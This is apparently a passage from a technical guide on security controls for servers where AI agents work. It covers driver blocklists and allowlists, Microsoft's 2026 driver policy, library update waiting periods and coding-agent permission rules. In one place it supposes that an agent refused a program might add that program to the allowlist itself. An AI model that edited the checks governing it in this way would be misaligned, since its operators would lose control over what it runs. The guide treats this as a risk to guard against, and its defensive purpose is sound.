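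A hypothetical example shows how lag and undisclosed flaws combine. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drivers have a serious flaw and that 50 of those flaws are public. The list on the machine includes 30 of the drivers with public flaws and no sound drivers. Of the 970 drivers not on the list, 70 are flawed. Finding that a driver is not on the list therefore lowers the chance that it is flawed only from 10 per cent to about 7.2 per cent, so the monitor still has reason to watch it.

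If the list had no lag, it would include all 50 drivers with public flaws. Of the other 950 drivers, 50 would still be flawed, or about 5.3 per cent. Faster updates could not reduce this figure further, because nobody has disclosed the remaining flaws. In general, if a share *p* of drivers is flawed and the list covers a share *c* of the flawed ones, the chance that an unlisted driver is flawed is *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*). When coverage is low, this is close to *p*, so the check gives the monitor almost no information.

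Coverage depends heavily on the age of the list. On a machine that still had the December 2019 list in 2022, a driver's absence from the list was no evidence about flaws disclosed in 2021. A monitor should therefore record the list's date with the result, as in "not on the blocklist of 12 December 2019", so that a reader can see that the list may be out of date. This list covers only drivers, so the result is meaningless for a library or a command-line tool.

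A monitor can also use the fuller, downloadable list without enforcing it. Microsoft holds blocks back because they might break working systems, but noting that an agent is using a listed driver breaks nothing. The monitor can let the backup run and watch more closely what the agent does with that driver. This requires some attention but avoids much of the delay that Microsoft accepts for the sake of compatibility.

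Other sources of warning are also worth checking, because one Microsoft system can offer a driver that another flags as vulnerable. On 25 November 2026, Defender flagged a file on a small Intel desktop computer as a vulnerable driver because of a flaw public since 2020. Wagener (2026), in *Windows Update*, traced the file to an Intel package, removed it, and found that Windows Update offered the same version again. Microsoft confirms that Defender's warning about this driver is valid and names a dozen ordinary gaming and hardware-monitoring programs that may be affected.

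WinFuture's *Windows Update verteilt trotz eigener Warnung anfälligen Intel-Treiber* (2026) adds that the package dates from December 2022, about two years after the flaw became public, and still has a valid Microsoft signature. The evidence comes from one computer. Defender raised no alert when the testers scanned the downloaded package, and they had not yet reinstalled the service to confirm that it produces the flagged file. Even so, a monitor that accepted anything signed by Microsoft and delivered through Windows Update would not have flagged this package. A monitor should give a specific warning about a known flaw more weight than these signs of approval.

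That warning may not stay visible, because users can exclude a program from Defender's checks. Microsoft says they can do this temporarily if a program stops working, but cautions that it may leave the computer more open to attack. A temporary exclusion can easily become permanent, because nobody has a reason to revisit it once the program works again. The operator should therefore give the monitor a record of every exclusion, including who added it, why, and when it is due to end.

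## Allowlists and the cost of refusing everything else

With a blocklist, a flawed driver stays usable until somebody lists it. With an allowlist, the machine refuses everything the operator has not named, including programs that nobody has examined. The US government's catalogue of security controls describes this as a "deny-all, permit-by-exception" policy and instructs organisations to review the list at intervals they set.

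The allowlist for the server with the nightly backup might contain the operating system, the backup program, a database and a few maintenance tools. If the agent downloads a free compression program to make the backups smaller, the server will not run it because it is not on the list. The program may be harmless, but the server blocks unlisted programs even without evidence against them. This makes the protection strong, but someone has to approve every harmless program before the agent can use it.

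### Location, publisher and hash

An operator can describe approved software broadly or narrowly. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015, NIST Special Publication 800-167) compares the main ways of doing this. "Whitelist" is an older word for an allowlist.

A location rule allows every program in a named folder to run. It needs the least upkeep, since new programs and new versions don't need new entries. It is also the broadest rule, because it covers any file later added to the folder. The guide calls location a very weak criterion by itself, but a stronger one if only authorised administrators can add or change files there. An agent that maintains a server may need to write to the server's program folders, in which case a location rule does little to limit what the agent can run.

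Under a publisher rule, the operator names a company, and the machine runs any software that company has digitally signed. The list needs updating only when the operator adds a publisher or a publisher replaces its signing key. But the operator then trusts every version of all the company's products. Sedgewick and colleagues point out that an organisation may want only one of a vendor's programs, and that the rule also allows old versions with known flaws. When they wrote, many publishers did not sign their files, so few organisations could rely on signatures alone.

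A hash rule allows exactly one file, identified by its cryptographic hash, a digest like the one used in signing. The hash identifies the file whatever its name or location. Hash rules are the narrowest form of approval and need the most upkeep, because every new version of a file has a different hash.

Windows offers these choices and some broader ones. Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules* describes levels of trust from the hash of a single file up to the certificate of a certificate authority, which can cover many publishers. The kernel's old rule of accepting cross-signed drivers was about as broad. For AppLocker, a Windows allowlisting feature, Microsoft's *Understanding AppLocker Rule Condition Types* recommends publisher rules for signed files. Microsoft's *Understanding the publisher rule condition in AppLocker* explains that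 publisher rules are easier to maintain than hash rules and more secure than location rules.

### A program with monthly updates

The difference in upkeep is easiest to see with a program that changes often. Suppose the vendor of the backup program releases a new version every month, and the June version fixes a flaw in the January through May versions.

An operator who uses hashes must add a new one every month. If the operator is late, the server refuses the new version and that night's backup does not run. The operator must also remove the old hashes, or the flawed May version will stay approved after the June version arrives. That makes twelve additions and twelve removals a year for a single-file program, and 480 of each for forty such programs. People notice a missed addition quickly because something stops working, but a missed removal has no symptoms, so old approvals are likely to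 accumulate.

An operator who uses a publisher rule avoids this work, and the June repair can run on the day of its release. However, the versions from January to May carry the same publisher's valid signature, so the server will also run any old copy left in a folder or an archive of installers. A real example is BGInfo, a small tool that displays a computer's details on its desktop. Microsoft advises administrators to block older versions because they are vulnerable. The latest version is repaired, but a rule that allows everything from BGInfo's publisher also allows the vulnerable versions.

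According to Microsoft's *Working with AppLocker rules*, a publisher rule can also specify the product, file name and version, and can admit that version alone or include earlier or later ones. As a compromise, the operator could therefore admit the June version and everything after it. The operator would then change the rule for each security fix instead of each release, but somebody would have to read the vendor's notices to learn which releases contain fixes. The rule would also admit the next version automatically, even if it introduces a new flaw.

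| Rule for the backup program | What the server admits in July | Changes to the list in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Any file in the program's folder | None |
| Publisher | Every version, and the publisher's other programs | None, unless the signing key changes |
| Publisher and minimum version | The June version and later ones | One, after the June repair |
| Hash | The July version, if the operator has removed the older hashes | Twelve additions and twelve removals |

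Sedgewick and colleagues recommend combining signatures with hashes for the greatest accuracy. The operator uses the signature to confirm that an update is genuine, then adds the update's hash to the allowlist. Sedgewick and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a significant burden.

Many products reduce the burden by letting an administrator name "trusted updaters", such as the program that installs security updates. Any file that a trusted updater adds or changes joins the allowlist automatically. The guide advises choosing these updaters carefully, because an attacker who compromises one may be able to compromise every machine that relies on it. If an agent can run the updater, the operator should also restrict the sources the updater may install from, because otherwise any package the agent chose to install would be approved automatically.

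### Where an allowlist is practical

Sedgewick and colleagues expect an organisation to need dedicated staff for an allowlist, much as it would for antivirus software. They consider allowlists generally infeasible for home and small-office computers without central management, but strongly recommend them for high-risk machines where security matters more than flexibility. For ordinary company networks, they advise weighing the security benefit against the disruption. They say a list that needs a lot of maintenance may still be cheaper in the long run if it prevents incidents that would be expensive to clean up, but they give no figures.

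An allowlist for an industrial control system can be short and stable because the system runs a small set of specialised programs. But the plant has to keep running, and wrongly refusing a legitimate program could do as much damage as an attack.

By these criteria, a server where an agent does the same few jobs every night is a good candidate for an allowlist. An agent that writes its own code is a harder case, because its new scripts are not yet on the list. Some allowlisting products can only permit or refuse a whole scripting language, usually by blocking the program that runs the scripts. Once the operator permits that program, every script can run, whether it renames a file or deletes a folder. Microsoft recommends blocking certain legitimate programs of this kind unless the business absolutely needs them, but an agent that writes code usually does need them. Its operator has to limit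 what the scripts can reach, for example with a sandbox.

The operator should run any allowlist in audit mode before enforcing it, and use the log to find legitimate software missing from the list. Sedgewick and colleagues say the trial should include installing updates, because a product that staff must switch off for every security update may be unsuitable. They also advise enforcing the list on a few machines first, since a mistake in it will probably affect many machines in the same way.

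App Control, the more powerful of Microsoft's allowlisting tools, can cause some disruption even in audit mode. Microsoft's *App Control Admin Tips & Known Issues* notes that some programs that run scripts may still block code or run it with fewer privileges.

An audit log is also useful when the operator never intends to enforce the list. It records every unlisted program that an agent started, which gives a monitor a short set of events to examine. The log cannot stop those programs, so it suits a machine where a person or program reads it promptly and the agent cannot do much harm before then.

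### The Windows driver policy of April 2026

In April 2026 Microsoft began refusing kernel drivers by default on Windows 11 versions 24H2, 25H2 and 26H1 and on Windows Server 2025. Under the Windows Driver Policy, a kernel driver may load only if Microsoft has certified it or it appears on a list of reputable older drivers from the cross-signing programme. The policy does not apply to ordinary programs.

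According to Waxman, Microsoft compiled the list of older drivers from billions of records of drivers loading over the previous two years and from developers' comments. The loading records are good evidence of which drivers people rely on, but much weaker evidence that a driver is safe, because a popular driver can have a serious flaw for years before anyone notices.

Each machine starts in audit mode. Microsoft originally required 100 hours of use and three restarts, or two on servers, before the machine began blocking drivers. An update to Waxman's announcement raised the hours to 250 from 9 June 2026 and left the number of restarts unchanged. Microsoft uses both measures because some drivers load when a computer starts and others only when needed. If a driver that the policy would block loads during audit mode, Windows resets both counts to zero.

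The longer trial can detect drivers that are used only once a month. A computer in use for 40 hours a week reaches 100 hours in two and a half weeks and 250 hours in just over six. If its owner prints labels once a month on an old printer whose driver loads only for that job, the 100-hour trial could end between two print runs, and Windows would then block the driver at the next one. With the 250-hour trial, the monthly job resets the count before the trial can end. A driver used only once a quarter still might not load during the trial, in which case Windows would block it later.

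A server that runs day and night reaches 250 hours in less than eleven days, so its restarts usually determine the length of the trial. If the server restarts once a month, the trial will take between one and two months.

This design breaks very little, but machines that depend on old drivers are the last to get protection. Some may never get it, because every use of the old driver restarts the trial. While a machine remains in audit mode, the policy does not block other cross-signed drivers either, so a company that keeps one old scanner may leave the kernel open to many other old drivers. Replacing the scanner, or finding a certified driver for it, would protect the machine from those drivers as well as from the scanner's own flaws.

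A fault in late 2026, which the driver policy did not cause, shows why Microsoft is cautious. Tyson (2026) reported in *Windows 11 lockouts being caused by legacy optical disc driver, says Microsoft* on 3 December that Windows updates since October had clashed with a driver from old disc-burning software and locked people out of their computers. KBY Technologies' *PxHlpa64.sys Windows 11 Boot Loop* describes machines that restarted repeatedly or stopped at the Windows logo. The fault occurred when virtualization-based security, which isolates sensitive parts of Windows from the rest, was on. One old driver was enough to make a computer unusable, so a policy that suddenly refused thousands of old drivers could do the same to many more computers.

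Owners may wrongly assume that their machines have finished the trial. In a comment below Microsoft's announcement, a driver maker said it did not know why at least one machine that should have been blocking drivers was still in audit mode. This is only one report. Microsoft documents a way to check the mode, and Windows logs the drivers it blocks, those it would have blocked, and the program that tried to load each one. A monitor should have access to this information.

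Reinstalling Windows also restarts the trial, which matters to operators who run agents on temporary machines. A server that has Windows reinstalled every week will never reach 250 hours, so it will never start blocking drivers under this policy. These operators can use App Control to set a stricter policy that applies from the start.

Microsoft is also trying to reduce the number of drivers that need approval. WinFuture's *WLAN, Kameras & Co* (2026) reports that the company plans to replace manufacturers' code for many devices with its own standard drivers, and to move the Wi-Fi driver out of the kernel. A flaw in a standard driver would affect more machines, but Microsoft could fix it without waiting for dozens of manufacturers.

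### Protecting the list from those it governs

An allowlist offers little protection if the software it restricts can change it. In the driver policy's original design, Microsoft signed the policy file, and the parts of Windows that run earliest during startup protected it. Microsoft said it did this to prevent malicious software with administrator rights from tampering with the policy. Those rights are enough to change most other settings on a Windows machine.

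In general, whoever is restricted by an allowlist should not be able to edit it. This matters for AI agents even when they have no harmful aim. An agent that cannot start a program it needs may treat the refusal as a fault and fix it by adding the program to the list.

Protection this strong can interfere with legitimate repairs. According to the change log in Microsoft's *June 23, 2026—KB5095093 (OS Builds 26200.8737 and 26100.8737) Preview* (2026), the driver policy could prevent people from recovering a computer, reinstalling its software or starting it from older recovery media. To solve this problem, Microsoft changed how Windows enforces the policy in July 2026, and said that machines already blocking drivers would keep their protection.

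However, the policy itself is now less well protected. According to Microsoft's current documentation, an administrator whose machine has the July update can turn the policy off without changing the Secure Boot settings. This probably results from the same change. The policy still blocks drivers that do not qualify, but an operator can no longer rely on it against software with administrator rights, including an agent the operator has given those rights.

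The operator can restore much of the separation by running the agent under an account that cannot change security policy and managing the allowlist from a machine the agent cannot reach. Sedgewick and colleagues report that most allowlisting products work only under central management anyway. They also describe users discovering and disabling the software as a typical problem. A monitor should therefore check any change to the list or to the mode it runs in, even if the account that made the change was authorized to do so.

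Exceptions to the policy need the same protection as the policy itself. Ordinary Windows users cannot exempt an individual driver. An organisation that writes drivers for its own use can, but Waxman explains that it must sign the exception with one of the keys that control Secure Boot on its machines. If the organisation keeps that key off those machines, software running on them cannot approve a driver. The organisation still has to examine the driver before signing, because the signature shows only who approved the exception.

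### Flaws in what the list admits

An allowlist keeps out unknown software but gives no information about flaws in the software it admits. The driver policy, for example, admits all certified drivers as a class. The security company Group-IB classified malicious drivers from 2020 to early 2025 by how criminals had obtained the signatures, and found that Microsoft's certification programme had become a more common route than cross-signing. Some shift was to be expected, because Microsoft was closing the cross-signing programme during those years. But a rule that admits everything certified would not have kept out the malicious drivers that had been certified. Legitimate drivers with undiscovered flaws pass such a rule even more easily.

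Microsoft's preference for allowlists over its own blocklist is consistent with this limitation, because an allowlist reduces the number of flawed components on a machine but doesn't make the remaining ones safer.

In the earlier hypothetical blocklist example, 970 of 1,000 drivers could still load, and 70 of these were flawed. Suppose the operator instead allows only the 20 drivers that the server needs, chosen without any knowledge of their flaws. An intruder or a malfunctioning agent would then have about 1.4 flawed drivers available on average (20 × 70/970), instead of 70. Yet each driver on the allowlist still has about a 7.2 per cent chance of being flawed, and the chance that at least one of the 20 is flawed is about 78 per cent.

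Refusing software by default also stops vulnerable software that nobody has had time to add to a blocklist. *Silent Killers*, a presentation archived by the hack.lu security conference, describes a criminal campaign that used more than 2,500 variants of one old driver, in a version that existing blocklists did not detect. A blocklist of hashes would have needed an entry for every variant, whereas an allowlist of hashes would have refused them all, even if nobody knew they existed. The security company Expel says that refusing old, uncertified drivers would by itself have blocked the driver used in one intrusion it documented. This is a single case from a company that sells security services, and the intruder might have found another driver, but the refusal would have required no prior knowledge of the flaw.

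An operator with an allowlist can also act sooner when a flaw in an approved component becomes public. Microsoft took two and a half years to block the old backup driver, but an operator who had approved that driver by its hash could have installed the fixed version in October 2023 and removed the old hash the same day. If the operator had instead approved everything from the publisher without setting a minimum version, the allowlist would have kept admitting the flawed driver until Microsoft blocked it.

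Operators can combine an allowlist with a blocklist, but Microsoft's downloadable blocklist contains rules that allow everything it does not name. An administrator has to remove those rules before merging the two lists, or the merged list will block only the known bad drivers.

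## Shared libraries: updating quickly or waiting

An operator who puts the backup program on an allowlist approves one product, but people outside the company that sells it probably wrote much of its code. A library is ready-made software that programmers build into their own programs instead of writing common functions themselves. The backup program might use one library to compress files and another to send them across a network, and each of these may use further libraries. If a program uses 10 libraries directly and each brings in 10 different ones, the program contains 110, and the indirect ones may bring in more.

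Whoever approves the program approves all of these libraries in practice, because the program won't run without them. The indirect ones usually get the least scrutiny. The operator has probably never heard of them, and the program's maker may not have chosen them either.

A fault in a popular library also reaches many products at once. Axios, a library that programs use to exchange data over the web, had more than 100 million downloads a week, and 174,000 other packages depended on it, according to a Datadog researcher quoted by the security company ReversingLabs. A package is a library or program prepared for download from a public registry, such as npm, the main registry for the programming language JavaScript and the source of axios.

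### Inventories, fixed versions and scanners

To manage libraries, an operator first needs an inventory of every library, including indirect dependencies, with its exact version. Microsoft will require a similar inventory from driver publishers.

Developers can also "pin" each library to an exact version, which is recorded in a lockfile that lists the releases to install. Without a lockfile, many projects automatically accept any new release within a permitted range, so a program built one day may contain different code when it is rebuilt the next. Pinning keeps out both tampered releases and fixes until somebody changes the lockfile.

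A vulnerability scanner compares the inventory with public databases of known flaws. A clean result, like that of a blocklist check, is valid only for the day of the scan. A match doesn't prove the program is at risk, since the program may never use the flawed part of the library.

Large programs can produce more matches than operators have time to handle, so they need to know which flaws criminals use. CISA keeps an official list of these, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. A security executive quoted by Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, said that about 95,000 flaws had received a catalogue number in 2026 by 10 November, while CISA had added only 217 to its list.

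A flaw's presence on CISA's list is a strong reason to act, but the list is incomplete. The security company VulnCheck keeps a broader one and counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). A third of these were in software for managing websites.

### A seven-day wait

Operators who update shared libraries quickly get fixes sooner, but they may also install tampered releases. Waiting gives other people time to notice the tampering. An operator usually can't tell on the first day whether a release is a fix or has been tampered with.

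Suppose the compression library in the backup program gets a new release, and the operator either installs it the same day or waits seven days.

| What the release turns out to be | Installed at once | Installed after seven days |
|---|---|---|
| A repair for a flaw disclosed that day | No exposure after disclosure | Seven days of exposure |
| A tampered release, exposed and removed on day 2 | Tampered code runs for two days | The operator never installs it |
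| A tampered release, exposed on day 12 | Tampered code runs for 12 days | Tampered code runs for five days |

The wait therefore leaves the system vulnerable for seven more days when the release repairs a flaw, but it avoids any tampered release that someone exposes within the week. If the tampering is exposed later, the wait only shortens the time the tampered code runs, which may help little if the code does its damage in the first hour.

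A waiting period is deliberate, whereas much of the delay in updating comes from inattention, reluctance or lack of staff. The update delay is the whole time between the release of a repair and its installation, whatever the reason. How long the operator runs a publicly known flaw also depends on when the repair came out:

*exposure after disclosure = (repair date − disclosure date) + update delay*

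If the library's maintainers release a fix ten days before the flaw becomes public, the term in brackets is −10. An operator who waits seven days still installs the fix three days before disclosure. A negative total means the operator is not exposed after disclosure, though an attacker who studies the fix may work out the flaw before it is disclosed.

*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) followed 832 flaws in Maven, a large collection of libraries for the Java language. For 17.9 per cent of them, projects had no repair to install until days or months after disclosure, which implies that the rest had one by then. *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) found a median of 99 days from disclosure to a repaired release across 1,285 flaws in libraries from the Apache Software Foundation. The two studies cover different sets of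 flaws, and their results are too far apart for an operator to plan around either one. If a repair takes 99 days to appear, though, waiting another seven days to install it lengthens the exposure by only about 7 per cent.

### The axios releases of March 2026

On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of axios from its lead maintainer's npm account, according to *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026). They were discovered roughly three hours later, as Datadog Security Labs reports, and were removed from the registry within hours of publication. Waiting 12 hours before installing new versions would have avoided them. Checking which account had published them would not have helped, because the account was genuine.

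Malicious releases are often detected quickly, at least in popular packages. In September 2025 an attacker published tampered versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which stayed available for roughly two hours. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, in which waiting to update could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) describes an earlier review by William Woodruff, who found that eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week.

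These reviews probably make waiting look somewhat better than it is. They cover attacks that somebody noticed and reported, which is more likely to happen quickly in popular packages that many people watch. Tampering in an obscure library, three levels down in the backup program's dependencies, might go unnoticed for much longer. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against malicious code that stays dormant, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that a release's age doesn't establish its integrity, and that delaying every update also delays repairs. Sonatype sells software supply chain security, but both points are correct.

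Another difficulty is that waiting helps only if somebody examines the release in the meantime. After an attack in August on a library for the Rust language, the programmer Willison (2026) called waiting probably the best current defence, in the hope that someone else would spot the problem. If everyone waited and nobody looked, the tampered release would reach everyone a week later. Automated scanners and security researchers can examine a release before ordinary users install it, so the week would still be useful if all users waited, but there would be no warnings from early users whose systems misbehave.

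Until recently, few projects waited before updating their libraries. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing library updates. It found 135 early adopters of Dependabot's waiting feature by the end of April 2026. Among the settings with a general delay, 64.3 per cent used seven days. GitHub has since made a three-day wait the default for updates that don't concern security, so developers no longer have to turn it on.

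A mistake in the settings can also cancel the wait without any sign. Tanaka and colleagues found one project that had misnamed the setting for a four-day delay, so Dependabot applied no delay even though the configuration file appeared to impose one.

Some tools instead check a release's publication records before installing it. *A Difference Without a Distinction* tested one such check and found that it could flag an attack only if earlier releases of the package had the relevant records. This was true of 17.5 per cent of attacked packages. The check can also block a genuine security update.

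In November 2026, the security company Socket reported another malicious npm release from a compromised maintainer account (*Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum*, 2026).

### How long repairs take and how soon attacks begin

A seven-day wait matters less if organisations already take much longer than a week to update. The telecommunications company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations in 2025. These organisations fully repaired 26 per cent of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38 per cent the year before, CyberScoop reports. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43.

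Part of the data came from Qualys, a company that sells scanning and repair tools. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion anonymised records from four years of the study. Each instance in these records is one flaw in one place, so a flaw on a thousand servers could count a thousand times. Qualys measured the share of instances still open at weekly intervals after CISA listed a flaw. At 28 days, 35 per cent were open in 2025, compared with 27 per cent in 2024. About 9 per cent remained in the long tail, with no sign of repair.

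Abbasi also gives a median of nine days from detection to closure, which seems to contradict Verizon's 43. Abbasi's figure probably measures the time to repair a single instance, and Verizon's the time to repair a flaw everywhere in an organisation. An operator may update most servers in the first week and take another month to find the last few. Qualys attributes the worsening results to workload, because the number of instances grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years while the median speed held steady.

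These figures cover all kinds of software, including operating systems and network equipment. For libraries alone, Hasan and colleagues observed 1,677 cases in which a project adopted a repair, and 85.3 per cent came after the flaw was public. Only 8.5 per cent of the adoptions were in projects that had automatic version updates configured at the time.

Attackers vary widely in how soon they exploit a flaw. Of the 495 exploited flaws that VulnCheck counted in the first half of 2026, 23.4 per cent showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication. For those flaws, even updating on the day of publication would have been too late to prevent the first attacks. The median time from publication to inclusion on VulnCheck's list was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

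The median covers only flaws that attackers eventually used, and most flaws are never known to be exploited. In that half-year, VulnCheck added 1.4 flaws to its list for every 100 published. Waiting an extra week therefore carries a small risk for a typical flaw, but it can be far too long for the few that criminals are already using. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31 per cent of breaches began with an exploited flaw, exceeding the share that began with stolen credentials for the first time in 19 years.

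### Separate rules for urgent repairs and routine releases

A few flaws account for most of the danger, so an operator doesn't have to choose one waiting period for everything. Suppose the backup program has 300 libraries, each with a new release every month, for a total of 3,600 releases a year. Assume that 36 of them repair serious flaws and that one is a tampered release that researchers expose within a week. Waiting seven days to install every release avoids the tampered one but leaves each of the 36 flaws open for seven more days, which adds up to 252 days of exposure. If the operator installs the 36 repairs immediately and delays only the other releases, it avoids both the extra exposure and the tampered release.

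This works only if the operator can recognise an urgent repair. The safest way to do so is to rely on an independent advisory that names the flaw and the repaired version, since a release's own description comes from whoever published it. Some maintainers repair a flaw "silently", without announcing that the release concerns security, so it looks routine and has to wait with the others. Hasan and colleagues found that when a silent repair came out before the flaw was disclosed, 88.3 per cent of adoptions still took place after disclosure.

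On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that requires US federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and allows them to defer lower-risk ones. The deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Agencies consider whether the affected system is publicly reachable, whether the flaw is on CISA's exploited list, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack would give. If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to repair it and must also check whether anyone has already broken in, CyberScoop reports. The check is necessary because an update doesn't remove an intruder who has already used the flaw.

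An operator could apply the same criteria to an agent's libraries, but would have to count the content the agent reads as a source of exposure. Even if a server cannot be reached from the internet, its agent may read web pages and emails from strangers, which exposes any flaw in the library that processes them.

Not all the tools support separate rules. They differ in whether a wait covers indirect libraries and whether security updates are exempt. If the wait covers only direct libraries, a tampered release can still arrive through one of the hundreds of indirect libraries the operator didn't choose. The same rules have to cover any packages an agent installs for itself.

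Even an update that nobody has tampered with can break things. After Microsoft's July release, Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws* (2026) suggested that ordinary users might wait a few days, because security updates often cause instability. An operator can use a waiting period to test the new version on a spare server, for example by restoring a file from a backup. If testing already takes a week, the wait adds no delay.

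### More flaws found and repaired in 2026

The number of updates to consider has risen sharply, and AI is one reason. Krebs reports that Microsoft fixed 1,093 flaws in its November 2026 release and more than 1,400 in October, compared with about 100 a month a year earlier. By then the year's total had passed 5,100. By July it had already exceeded the total for any full year in the previous 20, according to Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026). The numbers depend on what is counted, and Zero Day Initiative put the July release at 621 flaws, compared with 570 in Krebs's headline.

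In *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (May 2026), Microsoft says AI has helped its engineers and outside researchers find more flaws, but it also attributes the increase to better automation and more researchers taking part. Microsoft adds that advanced models were finding further problems, mostly of familiar kinds, in code it had already studied closely.

Other companies' software shows a similar rise. The research group Epoch AI counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws published by notable organisations in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July. The July figure was roughly five times the monthly record before April, when Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit flaws on its own. The security company Rapid7 counted 8,539 flaws of that severity from all sources in the second quarter, twice as many as a year earlier.

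APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes part of the growth in CVEs to organisations clearing backlogs and publishing more advisories. It also points out that many open-source projects are only now receiving sustained scrutiny. Many of the libraries inside approved programs come from such projects.

Exploitation has not risen at the same rate. Rapid7 found that the number of newly exploited flaws held roughly steady at 40 in the second quarter. Garrity traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same proportion as for flaws in general. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told CyberScoop that AI was finding more flaws overall, but not more of the few that matter.

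That conclusion may be premature. Garrity's figures end in June, before the largest releases, and he notes that exploitation often begins months or years after disclosure. AI also finds some of the flaws that attackers exploit. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* that a researcher using Anthropic's Claude discovered the one flaw repaired in Microsoft's November release that attackers were already exploiting. Its severity score was only 6.5 out of 10, so an operator who sorted the 1,093 repairs by severity alone would have put it behind many that nobody was exploiting.

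### The value of an old approval

Flaws typically sit in libraries for years before anyone publishes them. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months, or almost six years, between the first release of a flawed version and publication of the flaw. A reviewer who scanned a library two years after such a flaw entered it would probably have found nothing and approved it.

Faster discovery shortens the time before the approval is visibly out of date, even though the library itself is no worse. Suppose each of the backup program's 300 libraries has a 2 per cent chance per year of a newly published serious flaw. That is an average of 6 a year, or one every two months. If the flaws appear independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a month without one is about 61 per cent. If the rate rises fivefold, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. An approval that an operator could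 reasonably review every few months would then usually be out of date within weeks.

A recent clean scan, by contrast, may be better evidence of security than it used to be. If researchers with capable AI tools have examined a library closely and its maintainers have repaired what they found, the current version has been tested more rigorously than the library was in 2024. The old version lacks these repairs, and attackers can learn more about its flaws from each one that is published. Pinning a version for a week to avoid tampering is therefore much safer than leaving it pinned for two years.

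The databases that scanners use can also lag behind what researchers know. Anthropic said in May that Claude had made 23,019 findings in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI. Garrity could trace only 126 of them to published entries. Some of the others may be duplicates or false alarms, but an operator's scanner would miss any real flaw among them until somebody published it.

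Scanners can easily repeat the comparison every day, so the monitor can have a same-day result such as "no known serious flaw". That is more useful than an approval from March 2024, provided the inventory lists the version the agent is running.

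## Permissions, approvals and sandboxes for AI agents

A clean scan of the backup program's libraries is evidence about the program, but what an agent may do with the program depends on the permissions somebody sets for the agent. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write and run software for programmers, and their makers publish a good deal about how the agents' permissions work.

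According to *Permissions and sandboxing*, slides from a computer science course at the University of Texas at Austin, every permission system must define what the agent can access and when it must ask for approval. Codex has a separate setting for each. In Claude Code, permission rules partly control both, and an optional sandbox adds firmer limits on what the agent's commands can access.

### From a request to a running command

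To open a file or start a program, an AI model must request a tool, and the software around the model carries out or refuses the request. Claude Code first checks each request against three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets a matching request go ahead without the user's approval, an ask rule pauses it until the user approves or rejects it, and a deny rule blocks it. A default mode covers requests that match no rule.

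Suppose a programmer asks the agent to improve the script that starts the nightly backup. The programmer's rules let the agent read files, require it to ask before publishing to the company's shared code repository, and block it from the folder of secret keys. The default mode lets the agent edit project files without approval but requires it to ask before running other commands.

| The agent's request | What decides | Result |
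|---|---|---|
| Read the backup script | Allow rule | Goes ahead |
| Edit the script | Default mode | Goes ahead |
| Start the backup program as a test | Default mode | The user has to answer |
| Publish the new script | Ask rule | The user has to answer |
| Read the folder of secret keys | Deny rule | Claude Code refuses |

The rules can come from several files, including one for the user, one that everybody on a project shares and one that the organisation controls. Claude Code merges their lists, and a deny rule in any file overrides any allow rule. A company can therefore block the agent's file-reading tool from the folder of keys, and no employee can undo this with a personal allow rule. Allow rules merge too, so if one colleague adds a broad permission to the shared project file for convenience, everybody on the project gets it.

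### The 93 per cent approval rate

In practice, users accept 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic cites the figure in explaining approval fatigue, the tendency of people who keep clicking "approve" to stop paying close attention to what they approve. It does not give the number of users or prompts behind the figure.

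Approval fatigue would produce a high approval rate, but attentive users could too, since most requests in a coding session are probably harmless. The agent is usually doing what the user has just asked for. If users refuse 70 of 1,000 prompts, the approval rate is 93 per cent. They made no mistakes if exactly those 70 were harmful, but if 140 were harmful and they caught half, they let 70 harmful requests through.

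An operator needs other evidence to tell whether people are reading the prompts. A colleague can review a random sample of approved requests and count those that the user should have refused. Measuring how long users take to answer takes less work and also gives a clue, because a user who approves a long command within half a second hasn't read it.

The course slides treat a permission prompt that people click through without reading as a fault in the settings. If a request is always harmless, the user should write an allow rule for it, so that the remaining prompts are worth reading. The slides advise adding these rules one at a time, and only when the user can explain why skipping the prompt is safe.

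A rule that allows every command would also end the prompts. The instructor uses such a rule on their laptop, along with about 20 deny rules against well-known disasters, but warns students in the slides not to start there. The instructor accepts the risk because everything important on the laptop also exists elsewhere and because they review the agent's changes. The first reason doesn't apply to a company server that holds the only copy of some data.

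### A second model as the reviewer

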